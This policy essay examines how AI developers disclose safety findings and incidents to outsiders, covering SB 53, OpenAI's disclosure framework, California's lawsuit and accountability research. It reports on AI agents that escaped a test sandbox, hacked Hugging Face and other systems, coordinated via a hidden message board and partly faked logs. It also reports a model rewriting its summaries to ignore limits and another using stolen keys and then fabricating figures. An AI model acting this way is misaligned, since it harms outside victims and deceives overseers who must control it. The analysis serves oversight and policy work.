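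In the three states, officials might first hear of the finding on 1 July, 82 days after the specialists reached it. Legislators could set a deadline for developers similar to the 15-day limit for sponsors of drug trials, starting when a company concludes that a model has crossed one of its own thresholds. Reviewers might then become more reluctant to reach that conclusion. They could write that the model was "approaching" the threshold, and the company would have nothing to report until the next quarter.

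## How did outsiders learn of the 2026 incidents involving AI agents?

Outsiders learned of most of the 2026 incidents because a victim noticed an intrusion, researchers found traces on a public website, or a developer decided to publish. In Europe, developers also sent regulators some reports that the AI Act required. California's reporting law is not known to have revealed any incident, and a state official said it did not apply to the best-documented one, the attack on Hugging Face.

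### The Hugging Face attack, from 11 to 21 July

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was testing several models on a collection of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on those models reached the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers. The attack lasted until 13 July.

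Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public on 16 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions. Nobody had yet connected those actions to OpenAI.

OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, when the agents were already attacking OpenAI's own network. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised from this, on 20 July, that its own agents were the attackers, and announced this the next day.

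OpenAI (2026) wrote in that announcement that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on its new security controls. KQED reported that a spokesperson also told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard about the agents' behaviour before the alert.

More details came out over the next five weeks. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and "a few" more during other tests. On 5 August it told a security conference about a hidden message board that the agents had used to coordinate. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

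OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the attack two days after the first alert, which was fast. Most companies would have wanted longer to check the facts, and OpenAI had no clear legal duty in California to disclose it. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long.

### What OpenAI's staff had seen in May

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the service and let the hacking tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)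 reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Senior managers could not have passed this warning to an outsider, because they had not received it themselves. The board committee can ask executives for reports, but in June the executives would probably have answered truthfully that they knew of no serious problem. The warning would have been more likely to reach an outsider through an embedded evaluator with access to the monitoring records, or through an employee who had somewhere to report a worrying observation.

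OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. If an automated monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. These changes should help the company notice problems earlier, but they do not give outsiders a right to be told about those problems.

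### The limits on METR and Redwood

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

That assurance applies only to the questions the investigators could ask. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The period they reviewed also left out late May, when staff first saw the warning signs.

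The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI to learn what its managers knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the report but said it did not really discuss OpenAI's organisational failures. The investigators might not have had time to examine those failures in six days. A second investigation could have covered them, but OpenAI has not announced one.

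### Whether SB 53 required a report

On 10 August a committee of the California legislature held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident fit the known facts as follows:

| Kind of incident | What is known about the attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury | No |
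| A catastrophic risk that materialises | No known deaths, and no public estimate of losses near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but no known injury | No |
| Deceiving the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Hidden messages and, according to METR, partly faked activity logs | Arguable |

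Snow was almost certainly right about the first three. The fourth depends on two further questions.

The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not seem to cover ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI was running, although KQED thought it did. It measures whether a model can break into software, and OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to find out whether agents would fake their logs or pass secret messages. Some of the secret messages also date from May and June, when the models were still in training.

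Whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is less clear. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and that stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people. But about 700 agents took part, and some obtained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company called the attack a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions nobody directed. If it meant that, the incident seems to have demonstrated a higher risk.

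Snow also gave his answer 16 days before METR and Redwood published their analysis. Cal OES may have had private information from OpenAI by then. If it did not, it reached its view before some of the best evidence of deception was available. It does not appear to have publicly revisited the question. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

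If the law did require a report, the deadline depended on when OpenAI discovered the incident. Fifteen days from 20 July would put it at 4 August, after the public already knew. If the message board and forbidden internet access seen in late May had themselves counted as an incident, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. Even a short report might have led an official to ask what the agents were saying to each other.

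Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. An earlier version of SB 53, which counted damage to money or property, might have covered it, since cleaning up after the break-in must have cost Hugging Face money.

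OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the attack it has publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger, according to Mission Local. The obvious first change would be to remove the requirement that somebody be hurt before an incident must be reported. OpenAI's support for this change would be significant, because the company would probably have to file many more reports.

### Incidents that took months to come out

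In the next major case, which did not involve a security alert, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. That spring, they wrote roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

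Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to tell the public. OpenAI's explanation was that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

The second reason is weak because a repeat can be more informative than the first case. It may show that the fix did not work or that the problem is common. In the diabetes trial described earlier, a monitoring committee that had heard about one heart attack would still want to hear about the other 43.

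The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also disclosed incidents months after they happened. KQED had pointed out in July that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind did not prove that nothing had happened there, and in September Google confirmed events from May.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned, and when | Delay | How it came out |
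|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | Public, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | 5 days; 10 days | The victim, then OpenAI's choice |
| Early warning signs at OpenAI | Late May | Public, by 26 August | About 3 months | OpenAI's choice |
| OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki | Spring | Public, 4 September | About 4 months | Outside researchers and journalists |
| OpenAI's agents in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days | Notice to the government |
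| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | From April | Public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic's choice |
| Google | May | Public, September | About 4 months | Google's confirmation |
| An OpenAI model's unauthorised upload of a file | October 2025 | Public, 16 September 2026 | About 11 months | OpenAI's choice |

These delays can occur because a company doesn't notice what its agents have done, or because it notices and says nothing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI received an alert eight days after the attack began and told the public two days later. In the DSEwiki case, OpenAI's officials knew and decided against disclosure. Reporting deadlines can help when a company knows but stays silent. Detecting incidents sooner mainly requires better monitoring, although a victim can sometimes notice before the developer does.

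The Australian delay is probably the most troubling. California also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A government cannot close a security gap or warn the people whose records were exposed until it knows about the intrusion, and Australia's went twelve weeks without knowing. By contrast, DSEwiki's few readers lost very little by hearing late.

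### OpenAI's disclosure framework of 16 September

OpenAI admitted in September that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and less frequent than they should have been. It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had put them in a new model's system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a regular process for cases in which a model departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

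Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

- Cases that need little further work: OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation: within 12 business days.
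- Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party: no fixed time.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the third track. The invented case from earlier sections would most likely have gone there too, since the agent logged in to another company's server.

Drug trials, by contrast, set the shortest deadlines for fatal or life-threatening reactions. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for allowing more time in serious cases. They take longer to understand, and a full account could help other attackers before the victim has repaired the damage. But OpenAI could promise to give a brief first notice within a few days and the details later, as it did in July.

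The framework is still an improvement. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes OpenAI's promise to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which would have been a good reason to disclose the DSEwiki episode. The framework also covers behaviour that hurts nobody, so it applies to far more cases than SB 53 does. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI's staff decide what to publish. It gives an employee who disagrees with them no one outside the company to report to.

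OpenAI published six cases on the first day. In one, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 instances of such edits. In another case, a model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission to look up a company's earnings. When that failed, it made up the figures and presented them as real.

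Readers learned a lot from these reports about what can go wrong, but almost nothing about how often it does. OpenAI warned that the cases did not indicate how common such behaviour was. A regulator would want to know both, since 27 rewritten summaries in a hundred runs would be much more alarming than 27 in a million.

### Congress, federal agencies and other states

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records about the Hugging Face attack but received little, Mission Local reported in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry that month. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

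The public has so far learned little new from these inquiries about what OpenAI's managers knew. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Reuters reports that some legislators have proposed requiring independent security audits for the most powerful models.

The attorneys general of fifteen states, most of them led by Republicans, wrote to OpenAI separately. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. Preserving records matters because transcripts of what agents did may be the only evidence of a loss of control that nobody outside the company noticed.

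Pennsylvania's announcement said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that it never meant to release. The difference matters because many legal duties start at release, and officials who depend on public statements could easily be wrong about whether a model has been released.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Although his office could already question OpenAI at regular meetings under the 2025 agreement on the company's restructuring, he served it with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September.

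Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work, failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework, and "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena.

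California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, but the figure of 28 does not appear in the other coverage.

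IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases to the state and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The coverage does not explain what counted as losing control, and some of the cases may have been closer to an unauthorised upload than to the attack on Hugging Face. In late July OpenAI had written that it had found nothing else as severe as that attack, which could be true even if the total is over 80.

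Even if the number is right, OpenAI would not have had to report any of these cases as a loss of control under SB 53 unless somebody was hurt.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI provided very little in response to his subpoenas. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes him describing the response as publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports his office's claim that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

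OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its stronger safeguards and its new framework. He also said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

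Pusateri has a point about OpenAI being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too. Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But Pusateri's reply does not address the main complaint, that OpenAI withheld what the state asked for. OpenAI could have done that even if it published a great deal by the standards of its industry. Outsiders cannot check who is right, because neither side has published the full questions and answers.

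California's lawsuit claims unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests models, the return of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the nonprofit foundation and the company. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more to the company.

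As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegation that OpenAI broke the law. If the case continues, the state could demand internal documents through the court, including what the team wrote in late May and records of who read it. Some of those documents might eventually become public. The early heart data from Merck's painkiller trial came out that way, more than six years after the monitoring committee first saw them.

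## Does reporting to outsiders make internal judgment more careful?

Reviewers are probably more careful when they know in advance that a competent outsider will check their reasons. They have much less incentive to be careful if the outsider receives only a conclusion. The best evidence comes from psychology experiments and from pollution audits in India. Little direct evidence comes from AI developers, and most of it concerns outsiders who corrected a document after reviewers had finished it.

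Reporting to outsiders may make internal judgment more careful because people look for holes in their own reasoning when they expect someone else to look. In the invented case, six specialists tested a model for two hours per exercise. If they had known that an outsider would ask why they stopped at two hours, one of them would probably have asked first, while there was still time to run longer tests. The outsider might then have found nothing wrong with the report. This makes the benefit hard to measure, because an outsider who misses mistakes may also raise no objections.

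### What experiments on accountability found

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a research review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), found that accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it, or make it worse. People thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people reached a judgment than about what the judgment was.

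People who know what their audience thinks find it easiest to agree, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* also reports that accountability has to be established before the task, and that it works only on biases that come from neglecting information or from inattention to one's own reasoning. Questioning would not help a specialist who underestimates a model because nobody has invented a good enough test.

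*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common effect of accountability was that people took longer to decide. That usually means more effort, though people can also spend the extra time protecting themselves.

Fewer studies have tested professionals. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment that gave regulators and students conflicting, incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can help professional regulators recall information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to whatever they read last.

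*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Safety reviewers are in a similar position, because they answer to executives every day and usually know that the executives would like to launch. They would still answer to those executives if an outsider also read a report every few months.

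Outsiders are also easier to persuade than colleagues. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that political leaders have far more resources for manipulating voters' views than voters have for resisting. A developer with hundreds of specialists has a similar advantage over a part-time director or a small state office.

### Judging the reasons or the result

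An outsider can hold reviewers to account for their reasoning or for whether they turned out to be right. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* summarises an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for someone else. Participants who expected to explain their decision process made fewer choices that risked the other person's money for their own profit, while those who expected to explain the likely outcome made more. Executives who approve a risky model are in a similar position, since the company profits and outsiders bear part of the risk.

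Other results have been weaker. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither kind of accountability significantly improved people's moral judgments. It also cites an analysis of earlier studies in which accountability's effect on performance ratings varied greatly with who was asking and whether the study took place in a laboratory.

Holding people accountable for their process can also lead them to follow procedures for appearance's sake. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, which considers how to make intelligence analysts more accurate, warns that analysts may spend their effort on looking rigorous. Illinois's compulsory audits could have this effect on AI developers if auditors check only that staff completed each step. The specialists would then learn to document the two-hour limit neatly rather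 than do the harder work of running ten-hour tests.

But judging reviewers by results would be unfair when the dangers are rare. If specialists warn that a model could attack a bank and the company restricts the model in response, no attack will happen and the warning will look like a false alarm. A colleague who dismissed the same danger would probably look right, because most dangerous models will not cause a catastrophe in any given month.

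Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons, but who need different amounts of evidence before they raise the alarm. Accountability can change how much evidence an analyst requires without making the analyst any better at telling the countries apart. A safety reviewer who fears an outside critic might therefore write "we cannot rule it out" about every model. Outsiders would receive more warnings and might mistake this for more careful judgment.

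More warnings may be worthwhile when a missed danger could kill many people. But if every model gets the same warning, executives will soon ignore it, and outsiders will no longer know which model needs attention.

### A numerical example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer overstates a conclusion, for example by writing "unlikely" where the evidence supports only "we cannot rule it out", and gains 100 by launching a month earlier. It loses 1,000 if someone exposes the overstatement. A reader who sees only the conclusion exposes it 2% of the time, and a reader who sees the evidence exposes it 15% of the time.

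With the first reader, the developer's expected loss from exposure is 2% of 1,000, or 20, so shading leaves it 80 better off on average. With the second, the expected loss is 150, so shading leaves it 50 worse off. The developer breaks even when the chance of exposure is 10%.

The reader's power also matters because it affects the penalty for exposure. The table shows the average gain or loss from shading when that penalty is 300 (perhaps because the reader can only ask awkward questions), 1,000 (the reader can publish a criticism) or 6,000 (the reader can stop a release or impose a large fine).

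| What the reader sees | Exposure costs 300 | Exposure costs 1,000 | Exposure costs 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only (2% exposed) | +94 | +80 | −20 |
| Evidence (15% exposed) | +55 | −50 | −800 |

A reader who sees only conclusions can still make shading unprofitable, but must be able to impose a loss of more than 5,000, compared with about 670 for a reader who sees the evidence. California's confidential summaries seem closest to the top left of the table, since officials receive little evidence and have no express power to stop internal use. The EU's AI Office is closer to the bottom right, at least for models on the market.

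The reader's accuracy matters as well. Suppose the reader who sees the evidence also wrongly attacks 5% of honest conclusions, and each attack costs the developer 1,000. An honest developer now loses 50 on average, as much as one that shades its conclusions, so it gains nothing by being honest. To deter shading, the reader must be more likely to expose a shaded conclusion than to attack an honest one, by more than ten percentage points. This may be one reason Lerner and Tetlock found that a well-informed audience helps.

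Real developers do not know these probabilities, and nobody has measured them. The example also treats the developer as one person. In practice, one executive may get the credit for an early launch, and another may be in charge two years later when the exposure harms the company. The example covers only deliberate shading, but the two-hour limit could easily have been an honest mistake. An outsider with the evidence might catch such a mistake too, but the threat of a penalty would do little to prevent it.

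### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant usually chooses and pays the auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, often less than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

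With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit.
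- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also rechecked a sample of audits from the other plants, which kept the old system, and found that 29% of the reports had falsely put a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new arrangement, such false reports fell by 80%. Plants under that arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

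Some audit firms (9 in the first year and 15 in the second) worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

The most useful detail for AI policy is that both groups sent their reports to the same regulator. Reporting to an outside body that could close a plant had not stopped auditors from giving false figures. Before the experiment, the regulator hardly used the audits because it considered them unreliable, which gave auditors little reason to improve them.

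The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again, but no instrument can measure whether a model could attack a bank. Outsiders could still repeat the 40 exercises with a longer limit, so the method suits test results better than the conclusions reviewers draw from them.

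### Inspections of company auditors

Evidence from American company accounts is weaker but covers a longer period. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress made the auditors of listed companies answer to a new non-profit board that could inspect and fine them. Some foreign governments refused to admit the board's inspectors, so only some of the foreign companies listed in the United States had auditors who could be inspected.

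Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2016. Auditors within the inspectors' reach were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These results fit the idea that the prospect of an inspection made auditors more careful. But governments did not refuse access at random, and auditors may have issued some of the extra warnings to protect themselves.

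Oversight can also work by removing careless people. DeFond and Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reform, and that these firms had done poorer work than those that stayed. Their exit could raise the average quality of audits without changing how the remaining firms work. This effect would help much less with AI developers' internal reviews, because outsiders cannot replace the reviewers and there are only a few frontier developers.

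### Silence about bad news

In theory, a developer should gain little by leaving bad news out of a report, because the reader will notice the gap. Economists illustrate this with a simple game. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver earns more by guessing the number accurately, and the sender earns more when the guess is high. A sender with a 5 will show it. The receiver can then infer that silence means 4 or less, which gives a sender with a 4 a reason to show it too. The same reasoning continues down the scale, so the receiver should assume that a silent sender has a 1, the worst possible number.

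Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld a number. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, so they had some idea of how much they could get away with withholding. Receivers needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough.

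A California official who reads a developer's summary will rarely get that feedback. If the summary omits the score of 11 out of 40, the official may never learn that there was a score. METR was more likely to notice gaps in Anthropic's reports because it could ask questions and return to the same subject months later. A rule can also help, for example by requiring developers to disclose when they leave out test results and explain why.

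A legal duty to disclose does not help much if nobody enforces it. American law requires many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year of completion. DeVito and colleagues (*Lancet*, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that about 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. Drug companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not collected any.

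Missing results are easier to catch than slanted conclusions, because anyone can check the register and see that a trial's results are overdue. Even so, more than a third of the trials had posted no results. Outsiders have no comparable list of AI developers' internal safety reviews, so they often cannot tell that a finding is missing.

### When a duty to report discourages assessment

The main objection to reporting duties is that staff may write less down. Suppose the developer in the numerical example could also skip the tests altogether, again launching a month early and gaining 100. The reader notices missing tests only 5% of the time, in which case the developer loses 1,000, so skipping them earns 50 on average. Shading the conclusion when the reader can see the evidence loses 50. Giving the reader access to the evidence therefore stops the developer from misreporting its tests but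 also gives it a reason not to run them.

The developer could also take less drastic steps. Specialists could settle disagreements in conversation and keep the dissent out of the file. They could word their findings to fall just below a reporting threshold. Managers could also ask a lawyer to commission the review, because American courts generally protect communications made to obtain legal advice. Outsiders would then find it much harder to obtain the reviewers' discussion of the facts, though the protection wouldn't extend to the facts themselves.

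There is some evidence that technology companies respond to exposure by becoming more guarded about what their researchers write. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported allegations by current and former employees that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics about six weeks after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021. According to their documents, Meta suggested that researchers involve lawyers to keep their communications privileged, or describe their findings more vaguely. Meta said the allegations relied on a few examples chosen to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved almost 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

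The Meta case followed a leak and concerned a different kind of research, so it does not show how AI developers react to a legal duty. But the incentive is similar, and California's SB 53 may strengthen it, because a developer that never assesses its internal use has no assessment to summarise.

Developers have strong reasons of their own to keep testing. An executive who doesn't know that an agent can break into other companies' servers may soon face a lawsuit over it, and a company that hasn't written down its reasons will struggle to show that it acted in good faith. A major developer is therefore unlikely to stop testing for hacking ability. These incentives do less to ensure that dissent is recorded, because a company can run tests and act on the results without noting that one specialist disagreed.

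### Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

Aviation has dealt with the problem by making some reports confidential. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

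The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. The programme has received more than two million reports.

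A 2005 law gives American hospitals a similar protection. They can send analyses of medical errors to specialist safety organisations, and patients generally cannot use those analyses in lawsuits. The law does not protect the original medical records. A similar division could suit AI developers, with reviewers' opinions and disagreements kept confidential and test scores and transcripts available to a regulator or a court.

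The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot reports a personal mistake that the airline may not know about, while an AI developer reports on itself and also decides whether to use the model. A law that gave the company immunity in exchange for a report would remove much of the deterrent against shading the findings. The law could protect the specialist who wrote the dissent without protecting the company from the consequences of ignoring it.

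Confidentiality also has disadvantages for everyone else. Researchers cannot use pilots' voluntary reports to calculate how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots made it without reporting it. Patients may never learn what a hospital concluded about their injuries. If Cal OES fails to act on a developer's summary, the public can't tell.

### Evidence from AI developers

Outsiders have clearly changed some of what AI developers write and do, but it is less clear that expecting an outside reader has changed how internal reviewers reach their conclusions.

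| Case | What changed | How far it shows that the outsider was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, early 2026 | Anthropic revised the report, but not its overall risk rating | Strong for the revisions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It formally requested delays to models twice | Fairly strong for the delays, though it rests on the chair's own testimony |
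| Government institutes' attacks on classifiers | Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards | Strong for the safeguards |
| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | It raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" | Weak, because the models and the known incidents had changed too |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework, September 2026 | OpenAI promised to publish cases of misbehaviour regularly | Fairly strong, since it followed public criticism over a wiki that its agents had taken over |

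The first case is the most informative about written reasoning because the sequence is unusually clear. METR raised specific objections and dropped some of them after Anthropic revised the text. Anthropic also privately admitted that one of its experiments had problems, which it might not have done without somebody to tell. But all of this happened after Anthropic had written a draft. If its specialists had expected METR's questions from the start, they might have designed a better survey or experiment, and outsiders would have seen no correction.

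The delays at OpenAI come closer to showing that a decision changed. Executives may also have learned from the committee's repeated requests for more data to prepare better answers in advance. That would be the disciplining effect, but nobody has published the documents that could confirm it.

The change in Anthropic's rating is the hardest to interpret. METR had spent months criticising the reasoning behind its earlier "very low" rating, which could have made Anthropic more cautious. But by August Anthropic had more capable models and had disclosed that some of its models had broken into three organisations' systems. A careful company with no outside reviewer might have raised its rating for those reasons alone.

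In several of these cases, the outsider had evidence that the company could not easily dismiss. So did AstraZeneca's monitoring committee, which had newer data than the company had published. No known case shows a developer reaching a more worrying conclusion, or holding back a model, because its reviewers expected an outsider to read their work. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because a company would seldom have a reason to record it, and regular external review of these documents began only in 2025.

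### Better channels

The accountability experiments suggest that developers should tell reviewers about the outside reader before the reviewers design their tests. Stix and colleagues' 2025 proposal for system cards before internal use would help, because a developer would have to prepare its reasons before staff depended on the model. A developer could act even earlier by sending an evaluator the test plan. If the evaluator questioned the two-hour limit at that stage, the developer could respond by using some extra computing time, whereas the same question after launch would lead to an embarrassing correction.

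Gujarat's experience suggests changing who chooses and pays the evaluator. Developers could pay into a central fund, which would randomly assign an approved evaluator to each review. This would make it harder for a developer to drop an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked. Very few organisations can do the work now, so random assignment would make little difference until there are more. In the meantime, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers is a partial safeguard.

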